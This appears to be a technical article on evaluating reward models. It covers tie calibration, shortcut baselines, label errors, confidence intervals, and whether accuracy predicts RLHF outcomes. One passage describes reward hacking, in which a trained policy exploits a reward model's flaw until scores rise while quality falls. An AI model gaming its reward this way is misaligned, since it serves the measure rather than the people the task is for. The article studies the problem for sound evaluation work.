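| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 100% | 60% |

If pairs that humans rated as ties are dropped, the metric that ranks equally good outputs above one another still gets perfect accuracy. A reward model that did the same would push a policy towards one of four outputs that people like equally well.

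Three-way accuracy may not show what kind of mistakes a model makes, so Deutsch and colleagues split it further. Tie precision is the share of the model's ties that are also human ties, T_hm / (T_hm + T_m). Tie recall is the share of human ties that the model also scores as ties, T_hm / (T_hm + T_h). Model B's tie precision is 18 of 43 (42%), and its tie recall is 18 of 30 (60%). For rankings, the corresponding measures are the share of the model's stated preferences that are correct, C / (C + D + T_h), and the share of decided pairs that it ranks correctly, C / (C + D + T_m). Model B's stated preferences are correct more often than Model A's (63% against 52%), but it ranks fewer of the decided pairs correctly (51% against 74%).

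A is more useful for sorting outputs that differ in quality, and B is less likely to prefer one output without reason. The two-point difference in their three-way accuracy summarizes this poorly.

### Tie calibration

Under three-way accuracy, a scalar reward model is wrong on nearly every human tie, even if its scores for the two outputs differ only in the third decimal place. In the English–German data, Metric-X had a three-way accuracy of 0.325. A constant metric, which gives every translation the same score and so ties on every pair, got 0.534.

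Deutsch and colleagues' remedy is tie calibration, which chooses a threshold ε and counts a pair as a tie when the model's two scores differ by no more than ε. The procedure sorts the pairs by the gap between their scores, from smallest to largest. It calculates three-way accuracy with ε at zero, where only equal scores count as ties, then recalculates it with ε set to each observed gap in turn, and keeps the ε that gives the highest accuracy.

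Here is the procedure for six pairs, of which people called two ties:

| Threshold raised to | Pair that becomes a model tie | Effect | Three-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 3 of 6 |
| 0.1 | Human tie | Gains one | 4 of 6 |
| 0.2 | Decided, model had it wrong | None | 4 of 6 |
| 0.4 | Human tie | Gains one | 5 of 6 |
| 0.7 | Decided, model had it right | Loses one | 4 of 6 |
| 1.1 | Decided, model had it right | Loses one | 3 of 6 |
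| 1.6 | Decided, model had it right | Loses one | 2 of 6 |

A threshold of 0.4 gives the highest accuracy, 83%. Calibration works well if the model's smallest score gaps are on human ties and on pairs it would have ranked wrongly, but it improves accuracy little if human ties are spread evenly over small and large gaps.

Calibration raised Metric-X's score from 0.325 to 0.605 and moved it from eleventh place to first. MaTESe, which already tied on 71.9% of pairs, stayed at 0.582 and fell from first to fourth. Model A's 52% in the earlier example is uncalibrated, so it isn't fair to compare it with Model B's figure, which is two points higher. A tie threshold might well put A ahead, but that depends on the sizes of A's score gaps, which the counts don't include.

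### Objections to calibration

Calibration tries every threshold and keeps the best one, using the same data on which it reports accuracy. This inflates the reported accuracy somewhat, but the effect is tiny when there are enough pairs. In one check, Deutsch and colleagues chose the threshold on a random 10% of the pairs and applied it to all of them. Over 30 repetitions, accuracy never differed from the full search's result by more than 0.00005. Their datasets are very large, and a threshold chosen on a few hundred pairs would be less stable.

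A change of dataset is a bigger problem. Thresholds for the metric BLEURT-20 were chosen on WMT data from 2021 and applied to data from 2022, and the reverse. For English–German, accuracy changed by about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese–English, the thresholds did not transfer, likely because 23% of pairs were human ties in 2021 and 41% in 2022. With few ties in the data, predicting one almost never improved accuracy, so the best threshold was close to zero.

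Deutsch and colleagues reply that the comparison can be fair even if the threshold doesn't transfer. Every metric gets its best threshold for the current test set, so none is penalised for rarely producing ties. They also point to other evaluations that optimise something on the test data, such as tests of speech translation that assume ideal sentence boundaries. The reply is convincing for ranking models on one test set. It doesn't justify using a calibrated figure to estimate how well a model will recognise ties in new data, which requires a threshold fixed in advance.

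Thresholds also produce ties that are not transitive. If three outputs score 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. The paper accepts this as a limitation and notes that pairwise tests of statistical significance have a similar one. It matters little for counting correct pairs, but more for using the threshold to sort several outputs into groups of equal quality, because the groups would overlap.

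That example depends on counting a gap exactly equal to the threshold as a tie. *Ties Matter* describes a tie in its main text as a gap of less than ε, but the algorithm in its appendix also includes gaps equal to ε. The difference is negligible for scores with many decimals. With whole-number scores and a threshold of 1, scores one point apart are tied under the appendix's rule, while only equal scores are tied under the main text's rule.

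Using a single threshold also means assuming that a given score gap has the same meaning everywhere on the scale. Deutsch and colleagues tried relative gaps instead and found little difference. In the Chinese–English data, the ties introduced by calibrating Metric-X were mostly between high-scoring translations, which makes sense where most human ties are between two flawless translations. Reward models may face more varied ties, such as two bad poems or two good ones with different strengths, and the same threshold may not suit all of them. Deutsch and colleagues say they know of no way to prove that their method is fairer than the alternatives. They support it with experimental results and its resistance to the known tricks.

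### The all-ties baseline

In the last row of the six-pair example, every pair counts as a model tie, so accuracy equals the share of human ties. Calibration always includes this option, so calibrated accuracy can't fall below that share, however bad the model is. Readers therefore need to compare a calibrated accuracy with the accuracy obtained by treating every pair as a tie.

For English–German, that baseline is 0.534 and the best metric, Metric-X, gets 0.605, a gain of 7 points. For English–Russian, Metric-X is again the best, with almost the same accuracy, 0.606, but the baseline is 0.444, so the gain is 16 points. The baseline can even hide the fact that a metric tends to rank translations backwards. REUSE had a slightly negative correlation with the human scores for English–German, but after calibration its accuracy was 0.534, the same as the constant metric's.

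Liu and colleagues used tie calibration to evaluate VideoReward, the model they trained, on a benchmark of videos from recent generators. Annotators compared each pair separately on visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt, and also gave an overall preference. The table shows the percent accuracy on all three outcomes after calibration ("with ties") and on decided pairs only ("without ties").

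| Scorer | Visual quality, with ties | Visual quality, without ties | Motion quality, with ties | Motion quality, without ties | Overall, with ties | Overall, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 47.42 | 49.86 | 59.07 | 49.64 | 41.86 | 50.30 |
| VideoScore | 47.41 | 47.72 | 59.05 | 51.09 | 41.80 | 50.22 |
| LiFT | 47.53 | 55.97 | 59.04 | 54.91 | 39.08 | 57.26 |
| VisionReward | 47.43 | 59.03 | 59.03 | 60.98 | 56.77 | 67.59 |
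| VideoReward | 59.68 | 75.66 | 66.03 | 74.70 | 61.26 | 73.59 |

On motion quality, random scores get 59.07% with ties included, and three of the four reward models (VideoScore, LiFT and VisionReward) get practically the same. Random scores do best with a threshold that counts every pair as a tie, so about 59% of the pairs must be human ties. For the three models, calibration evidently also set thresholds that tie nearly everything. Without the random baseline, a reader might mistake VisionReward's 59.03% for moderate success.

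VisionReward appears to have some information about motion, since it ranks 61% of the decided pairs correctly. But a model beats the all-ties baseline only if the pairs where it picks a winner include more correctly ranked pairs than human ties. With 59% of pairs tied, that is hard even for a model with some skill, because its largest score gaps must reliably fall on pairs that people did not rate as ties. VideoReward beats the baseline by 7 points.

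Where ties are rarer, a random scorer no longer does best by tying everything. If *t* is the share of human ties, a random scorer gets *t* by always tying and (1 − *t*)/2 by never tying, so its calibrated accuracy should be about the larger of the two. The appendix to the VideoReward paper gives the larger of ½ and *t* instead, but this can't be right, because it is never below 50% and random scores got 33.67% on another benchmark in the same table. For overall preference, Li and colleagues count 20,997 decided pairs in this benchmark, and He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoScore2*, count 25,234 pairs in total, so the share of human ties is 16.8%. Never tying gives a random scorer 41.6%, close to the 41.86% in the table.

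LiFT scores 39.08%, below that baseline, even though it does better than chance on decided pairs. This happens because calibration can add ties but can't remove them. LiFT starts with many exact ties, and most of them are mistakes in a dataset with few human ties. If coin flips break those ties, LiFT ranks 57.26% of decided pairs correctly, which would give it a three-way accuracy of about 48%.

Three-way accuracy removes the fixed penalty or reward for ties, but a model can still improve its score by breaking its ties at random. Each broken tie gains half a point on average if people preferred one response and loses a full point if they tied. Random tie-breaking therefore raises accuracy on average when tie precision, the share of the model's ties that are also human ties, is below one third.

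### A fixed threshold instead

He et al. evaluated several of the same reward models on the same benchmark without searching for the best threshold. For models with decimal scores, they treated two videos as tied if the scores differed by no more than 5% of the model's score range, which is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 5.

For VisionReward on visual quality, both papers report 59.03% without ties. With ties, Liu and colleagues report 47.43% and He and colleagues 35.89%. The two teams seem to have used the same scores, since their figures without ties are identical, so the gap of more than 11 points with ties most likely comes from the threshold. VideoReward's accuracy with ties also drops between the two papers, from 59.68% to 53.21%, while its accuracy without ties barely changes.

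A fixed threshold avoids tuning on the test data, but the range of a scale is a poor guide to how widely a model's scores vary. With ties included, VideoScore v1.1 comes second on visual quality in He and colleagues' table, at 47.41%, and last on overall preference, at 16.79%. Both figures match the share of human ties, and the overall preference figure matches to two decimal places. The gaps between its scores for the two videos in each pair were almost certainly all smaller than 5% of the range, so it tied on every pair and its accuracy depended only on how often humans chose a tie.

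A better compromise is to choose the threshold on separate pairs from the same source, with about the same share of human ties, and then keep it fixed for the test. This keeps the test data out of the choice and adapts the threshold to each model's scale. The failed transfer for Chinese–English suggests that the two sets of pairs have to be similar.

### Tests with several correct answers

A benchmark can use prompts with several correct answers instead of asking annotators to identify ties. If a prompt asks for a prime number below 20, then 7, 11 and 13 are equally correct and 9 is wrong. A good reward model should give the three primes about the same score, well above the score it gives 9.

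Malik and colleagues combine two measures to score the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, where prompts have several correct answers. The first is whether the reward model scores every correct answer higher than every incorrect one. The second is whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the correct answers.

Suppose a reward model scores the primes 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5, and the wrong answer 0.6. The margin between the lowest prime and the wrong answer is 0.9, which is larger than the spread of 0.5 among the primes. Another model scores the primes 5.0, 2.0 and 1.5, and the wrong answer 0.6, so its margin is also 0.9 but its spread is 3.5. Both models rank every prime above the wrong answer, so pairwise accuracy would be 100% for both. But a policy trained with the second model could gain more reward by switching between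 correct answers than by correcting a wrong one. Malik and colleagues justify the test on the grounds that the push towards correctness should be stronger than the push towards less varied correct answers.

The test needs no tie threshold, since it compares one gap with another. Multiplying all scores by ten doesn't change the result, whereas a fixed ε would have to be multiplied by ten too. The test can't replace human ties, because equal correctness is easy to establish for prime numbers but not for two poems that appeal to people for different reasons.

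*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 1,763 of the benchmark's 1,865 cases, leaving out the ties subset because it does not fit the paper's set-up. The 102 missing cases are about 5% of the total but determine a sixth of the official score, which is an unweighted average over six domains. An average over the other five domains is therefore not comparable with the official score.

### What a report of accuracy must state

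Publishing the five counts in the example with Models A and B is more useful than publishing a single accuracy percentage, because anyone can use the counts to calculate accuracy under all four rules, as well as precision and recall for ties. A single percentage can't be converted from one rule to another without at least the model's tie rate. Publishing the individual scores is more useful still, because readers can also try other thresholds.

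Along with the counts, the report should state where the human ties come from, since a tie button, a "both bad" button and two equal ratings record different things. It should also state whether the evaluator removed any pairs beforehand. If the model's ties depend on a threshold, the report should give its value, the data used to choose it, and whether a gap equal to the threshold counts as a tie. Three-way accuracy also needs two baselines, the score for calling every pair a tie and the score for picking a winner in every pair by coin flip. With 30 human ties in 100 pairs, these are 30% and 35%, and Model B's 54% should be compared with the higher one.

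## What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Pairwise accuracy depends heavily on the choice of test pairs, even when evaluators publish how they counted ties. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that top reward models at the time exceeded 95% on RewardBench, while the best score on the harder JudgeBench was 64.3%. Benchmark builders can set the difficulty directly. For example, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) leaves out pairs of research reports whose quality scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100. An accuracy of 75% may be poor on one test and excellent on another, and two models that both score 75% on the same test can still behave very differently.

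### Shortcuts

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of answers. People preferred the longer answer in 800 pairs and the shorter one in 200.

| Scorer | Right where people preferred the longer answer | Right where people preferred the shorter answer | Accuracy | Accuracy if the two kinds were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 600 of 800 | 150 of 200 | 75% | 75% |
| Model K | 720 of 800 | 30 of 200 | 75% | 52.5% |
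| Always pick the longer answer | 800 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 80% | 50% |

Model J's errors are unrelated to length, while Model K has learned little except that longer answers tend to win. A rule that only counts words beats both. The best rule that ignores quality gets 80%, which is a more informative baseline here than the 50% from guessing. Some imbalance toward longer answers is normal. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer responses are over-represented among chosen responses in preference datasets.

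In video benchmarks, knowing which generator made each video is a shortcut to predicting human preferences. Li and colleagues, who built IsoVRBench, predicted these preferences without looking at any video. For each pair, they picked the generator that had won more of the other comparisons between the same two generators. This got 77.4% of the labels right on VideoGen-RewardBench, 74.1% on GenAI-Bench and 78.2% on part of VBench-2.0. VideoReward, which takes the videos as input, got 73.2%, 69.9% and 50.6% on the same pairs. On GenAI-Bench, only two of the nine reward models they tested clearly beat the generator-based predictions, with about 81%.

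Better generators make better videos, so a good judge would also agree with this predictor most of the time. There is some evidence that VideoReward relies on the shortcut. On VBench-2.0, it favoured the two generators in its training data more often than people did, and the other two less often. But there were only four generators, and Li and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at one in eight, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

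### IsoVRBench

IsoVRBench mostly avoids the shortcut by changing one property of a video at a time. The researchers generate a video (the anchor) from a prompt, then produce a worse version with a known alteration, or intervention. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of eight interventions. The table gives the percent accuracy of the three reward models with the highest averages, counting model ties as wrong.

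| Intervention | What is different in the worse video | VideoReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Six segments of the anchor in a new order | 60.8 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 100 |
| Frame Hold | Repeated frames, so the motion stutters | 71.6 | 54.2 | 49.5 | 93 |
| Motion Re-gen | New motion between the anchor's keyframes | 84.7 | 68.3 | 54.3 | 100 |
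| Attribute Edit | One detail of the prompt changed or missing | 74.1 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 98 |
| Reduced Steps | 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 84 |
| Aligned Weak Gen | Weaker generator, same first frame | 73.6 | 75.0 | 69.2 | 98 |
| Weak Gen (5B) | Weaker generator, same prompt | 77.9 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 98 |
| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | Still weaker generator, same prompt | 64.9 | 79.4 | 81.6 | 100 |
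| Average | | 73.3 | 69.7 | 68.4 | 96.4 |

The last three interventions change several properties at once, to resemble the pairs in ordinary benchmarks. Raters compared 45 pairs per intervention to check that people can see the differences. These were mixed with 64 pairs of identical clips, all of which the raters correctly called ties. Their 100% accuracy on shuffled videos means 45 out of 45, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 92%. Even 92% is far above the best reward model's 60.8%.

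PickScore and UnifiedReward-Flex have almost the same average, but PickScore is 14 points better at spotting regenerated motion and 9 points worse at spotting reduced denoising. PickScore scores each frame separately, so it can't use the order of the frames, yet it has the second-highest average of the nine. General vision-language models prompted as judges have the same weakness. GPT-4.1 averages 70.1% but gets only 58.9% on shuffled videos.

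Li and colleagues tested whether the models were seeing too few frames by varying the number from 4 to 48, where a model could accept that many. Adding frames raised accuracy on shuffled videos by only 1.5 points on average, and the best result from any model was 66.1%. They also found no significant correlation between accuracy on shuffled videos and accuracy on any of five published benchmarks. But with nine models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

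A more serious objection is that these pairs aren't natural human preferences. Nobody choosing between two real generators sees a clip next to the same clip in the wrong order, so failing on such pairs may not matter much. Li and colleagues responded by training reward models on 160,000 constructed pairs and testing them on human labels. Both models share VideoReward's architecture and base model.

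| Reward model | Training labels | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench | VBench-2.0 | MJ-Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | Human | 73.2 | 69.9 | 56.3 | 66.4 |
| IsoVRM-Q2 | Constructed | 71.5 | 67.9 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| IsoVRM-VR | Human, then constructed | 73.3 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 69.0 |

IsoVRM-Q2 was trained without human preference labels, yet it comes within two points of VideoReward on two benchmarks and beats it on a third. (MJ-Bench-Video has only 116 pairs, too few to support strong conclusions.) Leaving out the three generator interventions lowered IsoVRM-Q2's score by at most 1.9 points on the three benchmarks other than VBench-2.0, so most of what it learned came from pairs where both videos had the same generator. These results are good evidence that constructed pairs carry information about human preferences, but weaker evidence about shuffled frames in particular,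 because the training mixed all the interventions together.

### Length and style in text

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) takes correct and incorrect answers, mostly written by the same language model, and presents each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the "hard" pairs, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones. Skywork-Reward, a leading model in 2024, scored 70.1% overall but 46.6% on the hard pairs, which is worse than guessing.

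Some newer reward models are instead biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pad correct answers to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They compared both versions with incorrect answers of ordinary length. An older reward model ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one much more often when the correct answer was padded. Several current models did so less often with padding, probably because their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and overcorrected. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" also reduced accuracy, by 22.6% on average.

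A reward model's preference for longer or more structured answers is a mistake only if people don't share it. To test whether people share such preferences, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected human judgements on pairs that differed mainly in one feature. Across five features, reward models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed with people about 15% of the time over lists and other structure, but more than half the time over jargon and vagueness. A single accuracy figure would combine the preference for structure, which people mostly share, with the preferences for jargon and vagueness, which they mostly don't. Test pairs can also come from real votes, as in *BiasReducer* (2026), which uses Chatbot Arena comparisons where style and human preference conflict.

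### Different requests and different domains

In most of these tests, one answer counts as better for everybody. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) varies what the user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then four prompts that each suit only one of the answers. On the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse and formal answer suits a request for a legal definition, while a long and casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ranked the answers by general quality and ignored the prompt would get exactly 50%, because every pair of answers appears twice with opposite labels.

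The best of 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 69.97% accuracy. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model prompted to rank all four answers at once, reached 69.77%. Skywork picked the best of the four answers 49.16% of the time and Qwen 49.27%. But Zhou and Li also wrote every prompt in three wordings and checked whether a model ranked the answers in the same order each time. Skywork did so in 57.95% of cases and Qwen in 16.34%. Since the two models are about equally accurate, Skywork's greater consistency is a good reason to prefer it. Consistency alone would not be enough, because a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

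One weakness of RMGAP is that language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Skywork model and a private reward model on human votes, using only pairs where the voter had picked a winner. The company behind Chatbot Arena had trained the private model on over five million human preferences.

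| Domain | Pairs | Private model | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert topics | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Across all 891 pairs, accuracy is about 75% for the private model and 62% for Skywork. Both models do much better than this on maths, and Skywork does slightly worse on code. The two models' scores also produced very different rankings of 18 chatbots on everyday questions, with a correlation of only 0.25.

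### Wrong labels

A reward model can also lose points for a correct choice when the benchmark's label is wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 benchmark questions. If a label is correct, stronger models should match it more often than weaker ones, so Land and Bikel flagged questions where the reverse was true. They used GPT-5.4 to check the results, and it classified 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or lacking a single best answer, compared with 3% of the others.

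The method flagged about 5% of questions overall, but 21% in RewardBench 2's instruction-following subset and 32% among RM-Bench's hard chat pairs. Many errors come from mechanical rules for building pairs. In RM-Bench, for example, the "correct" answer may be so short that a detailed answer with one planted error is arguably more useful. Label errors explain only part of Skywork-Reward's 46.6% accuracy on hard pairs. The method flagged about 13% of hard pairs, averaged over RM-Bench's four domains. Even if all of those labels were wrong and had counted against the model, correcting them would raise its accuracy to just under 60%.

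Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel can't tell which, because the training data isn't public. Either way, correcting the labels would probably shrink its lead.

Land and Bikel's method has a weakness because strong models can share a mistake. Other evidence conflicts with their findings. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), doctoral students re-annotated 50 RewardBench pairs that the best models often got wrong, and agreed with the original labels 98% of the time. The mix of questions may explain part of the conflict, since about half of RewardBench consists of reasoning questions, and Land and Bikel flagged fewer than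 1% of those.

### The size of the gap

Accuracy also doesn't reflect the size of the reward gap, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. In an example from RM-Bench, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that wrongly used "entanglement" instead of "superposition". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

Suppose two reward models make the same 250 mistakes on 1,000 pairs, but the first scores each wrong output 0.1 higher than the preferred one, and the second scores it 3 higher. Both models are 75% accurate. With a β of 0.5, the optimal policy for the first model shifts the odds towards each wrong output by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 400 for the second.

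*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that a reward model's scores can change substantially while its accuracy barely changes. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some of the pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved at about 16% swapped labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

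Smaller gaps are expected here, because random swaps make the Bradley–Terry model less certain without changing which response it should favour. More surprisingly, the model trained with 10% of the labels swapped disagreed with the original on 11% of pairs, although its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. About 6% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

### Sampling error

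A different sample of pairs would have given a slightly different accuracy. For *n* independent pairs and an accuracy of *a*, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}, \qquad a \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}.$$

An accuracy of 73% on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval of about ±2.8 points, or 70.2% to 75.8%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many pairs. For the private model in *DualEval*, the intervals range from ±4.4 points on everyday questions to ±6.3 on other expert topics. The model's higher accuracy on maths than in the other three domains is therefore probably real, but the differences among those three could easily be noise. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Wrong labels and an unbalanced mix of pairs would distort the result just as much in a test of a million pairs.

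The formula assumes that pairs are independent, which isn't true when they share a prompt. A reward model that misinterprets a prompt will probably get several of its pairs wrong. In RMGAP, Skywork ranks the preferred answer above a given rival 70% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would rank the preferred answer above all three rivals only 34% of the time (0.7³), but it does so 49% of the time because its errors are concentrated on certain prompts.

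If 1,000 pairs come from 100 prompts with ten pairs each, and results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be for independent pairs. The interval widens from ±2.8 to ±5.3 points. With perfect correlation there would be only 100 independent observations, and the interval would be ±8.7. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general formula for such clustered standard errors. On three benchmarks with related questions, the clustered errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times as large as the simple ones. Another method is to resample whole prompts, with all their pairs, and see how much the accuracy varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrased questions, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small.

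### Comparing two models

Suppose one reward model gets 73% and another 76% on the same 1,000 pairs. Treating the results as two separate experiments gives a difference of 3 points with an interval of ±3.8, so the models can't be told apart. But this ignores the fact that both models faced the same easy and hard pairs. A paired comparison uses the individual results:

| | 76% model right | 76% model wrong |
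|---|---|---|
| 73% model right | 690 | 40 |
| 73% model wrong | 70 | 200 |

The 890 pairs on which both models were right or both were wrong don't contribute to the difference in accuracy, which leaves 110 pairs, split 70 to 40. McNemar's test calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven, which is about once in 200 tries. The interval for the difference shrinks to ±2.0 points, so the 76% model is very likely better on pairs of this kind. If pairs share prompts, the paired calculation needs the same adjustment for clustering.

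The gain from a paired test depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If the two models had disagreed on 290 pairs, split 160 to 130, the difference would again be 3 points, but the interval would be ±3.3 and the result would be inconclusive. A paired test also requires each model's result on each pair, which papers often leave out. In *DualEval*, the private model leads Skywork by 6 points on other expert topics, with an unpaired interval of ±9.1. Both models scored the same 200 pairs, so a paired test might have been conclusive, but the published percentages aren't enough to run one.

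Models J and K both get 750 pairs right, so a paired test on the full set would find no difference between them. Separate tests on the two kinds of pair would show K ahead by 15 points where people preferred the longer answer and J ahead by 60 points where they preferred the shorter one.

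## Whether higher accuracy produces a better trained model

A more accurate reward model tends to produce better results, but the strength of the link depends on how developers use the scores. Accuracy predicts results fairly well when they use the scores to choose among a fixed model's outputs. It is a much weaker predictor when they use the scores to train a policy with reinforcement learning, especially if the reward models being compared are all decent already.

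Reinforcement learning weakens the link between accuracy and the quality of the trained model because it changes the outputs. Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of pairs, but the policy moves towards whatever scores highly and may soon produce outputs unlike those pairs. The reward model overrates some of these high-scoring outputs. Suppose it gives far too high a score to any poem containing the word "shimmering". If two test poems in a hundred contain the word, the flaw lowers accuracy by at most a few points. But if the policy sometimes uses the word, training will reinforce it until every poem contains it and the reward is at a record high, although readers like the poems less. This is reward hacking, an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

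### A test with a known true reward

Judging a trained policy normally takes new human votes. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) avoided this by using a reward model in place of human preferences. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, swapping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, giving 90 pairs.

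For every combination, they measured the copy's accuracy on RewardBench and optimised a Llama 3 policy on the copy's scores. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement in true reward the policy achieved. For example, if optimising the true reward directly would raise it by 2.0, and optimising the copy raises the true reward by 1.2, the policy achieves 60% of the possible improvement.

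Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation between accuracy and outcome of 0.75 for best-of-N selection with 1,280 samples per prompt, and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They call this a weak positive correlation, which seems too harsh for figures of that size. Still, reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. The experiment also favours accuracy as a predictor, because its ten reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, while the reward models available to a developer differ in many other ways.

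Wen and colleagues then varied the answers in the test pairs. Using answers from the policy about to be optimised made no consistent difference. Of five sets of answers, the policy's own gave the lowest correlation for best-of-N (0.64) and the highest for PPO (0.65). The quality of the answers mattered more. The most informative pairs for best-of-N contained a middling answer and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a very good answer and a middling one. This is probably because PPO pushes the policy further, to a point where most of its answers are good and the reward model has to distinguish between good answers.

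The correlation for PPO also fell steadily as the researchers paraphrased more of the test prompts, making them differ from the prompts used for optimisation. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

Calibration error was only weakly correlated with results (0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO). This is weaker evidence against calibration than it looks, because best-of-N ignores the size of the reward gap and the PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. That penalty makes the best policy depend on the size of the gap.

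### How much of a reward gain is real

Wen and colleagues also worked out what the relationship should be in the simplest case. Suppose a reward model's score *r* is the true score *r*\* plus random noise that has nothing to do with the output. The highest-scoring outputs are then better than average, but also luckier than average, just as the student with the top mark in an exam will probably do slightly worse on a retake. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. If the true scores and the noise follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances σ_r² and σ², then

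$$\mathbb{E}[r^{*} \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}\, r = \rho^2 r,$$

where ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true scores. Only the fraction ρ² of any gain in reward is real. Accuracy depends on ρ as well, because a pair counts as correct when the measured gap and the true gap have the same sign. For normal distributions, the probability of that is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

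Wen and colleagues solve an equivalent integral numerically. The closed form gives these values:

| Accuracy | Share of the reward gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 65% | 21% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 79% |
| 95% | 98% |

In this simple case, accuracy would be the only measure needed. Two reward models with the same accuracy would produce the same share of real improvement, and optimising harder would never make the policy worse.

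The experiments did not always follow the curve. As best-of-N selection drew on more samples, the true reward hardly dropped when it came from the model trained without swapped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every copy when it came from a model trained with 15% of labels swapped. Independent noise can't cause such a fall, so some of the errors must have depended on the outputs, as in the "shimmering" example. A reward model can have the same accuracy whether its errors are random or depend on the outputs.

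### Policies judged by human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested the link with human votes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, with ties excluded when calculating accuracy. The other contains 2,555 prompts whose answers can be checked, such as maths and coding problems, with 32 sampled answers to each.

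They chose nine reward models, mostly popular ones with high RewardBench scores, and used each to train a policy. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer the reward model scored highest became the chosen output, and one picked at random from the ranking became the rejected output. The researchers then trained Llama on these pairs with DPO and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where these and three unmodified models received 12,190 votes in six days.

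The ratings of the nine policies ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for Llama before training. Four policies were rated slightly below their starting point, though within the margin of error. Accuracy on the human preference pairs was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of about 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers used each reward model's results in its weakest categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but a difference of 0.03 is no evidence for it.

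Another measure, how well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall, had almost no correlation with the ratings, so it can't replace accuracy on individual answers. RewardBench scores had a negative correlation, partly because of how the researchers chose the reward models. All nine scored highly on the benchmark, so their scores varied little.

Nine models are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 across nine models runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers found this one by comparing many combinations of metrics and categories. DPO is also an undemanding test of a reward model, because the reward models only ranked answers that Llama had written before training and did not score what the policy wrote afterwards.

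### Best-of-N tests

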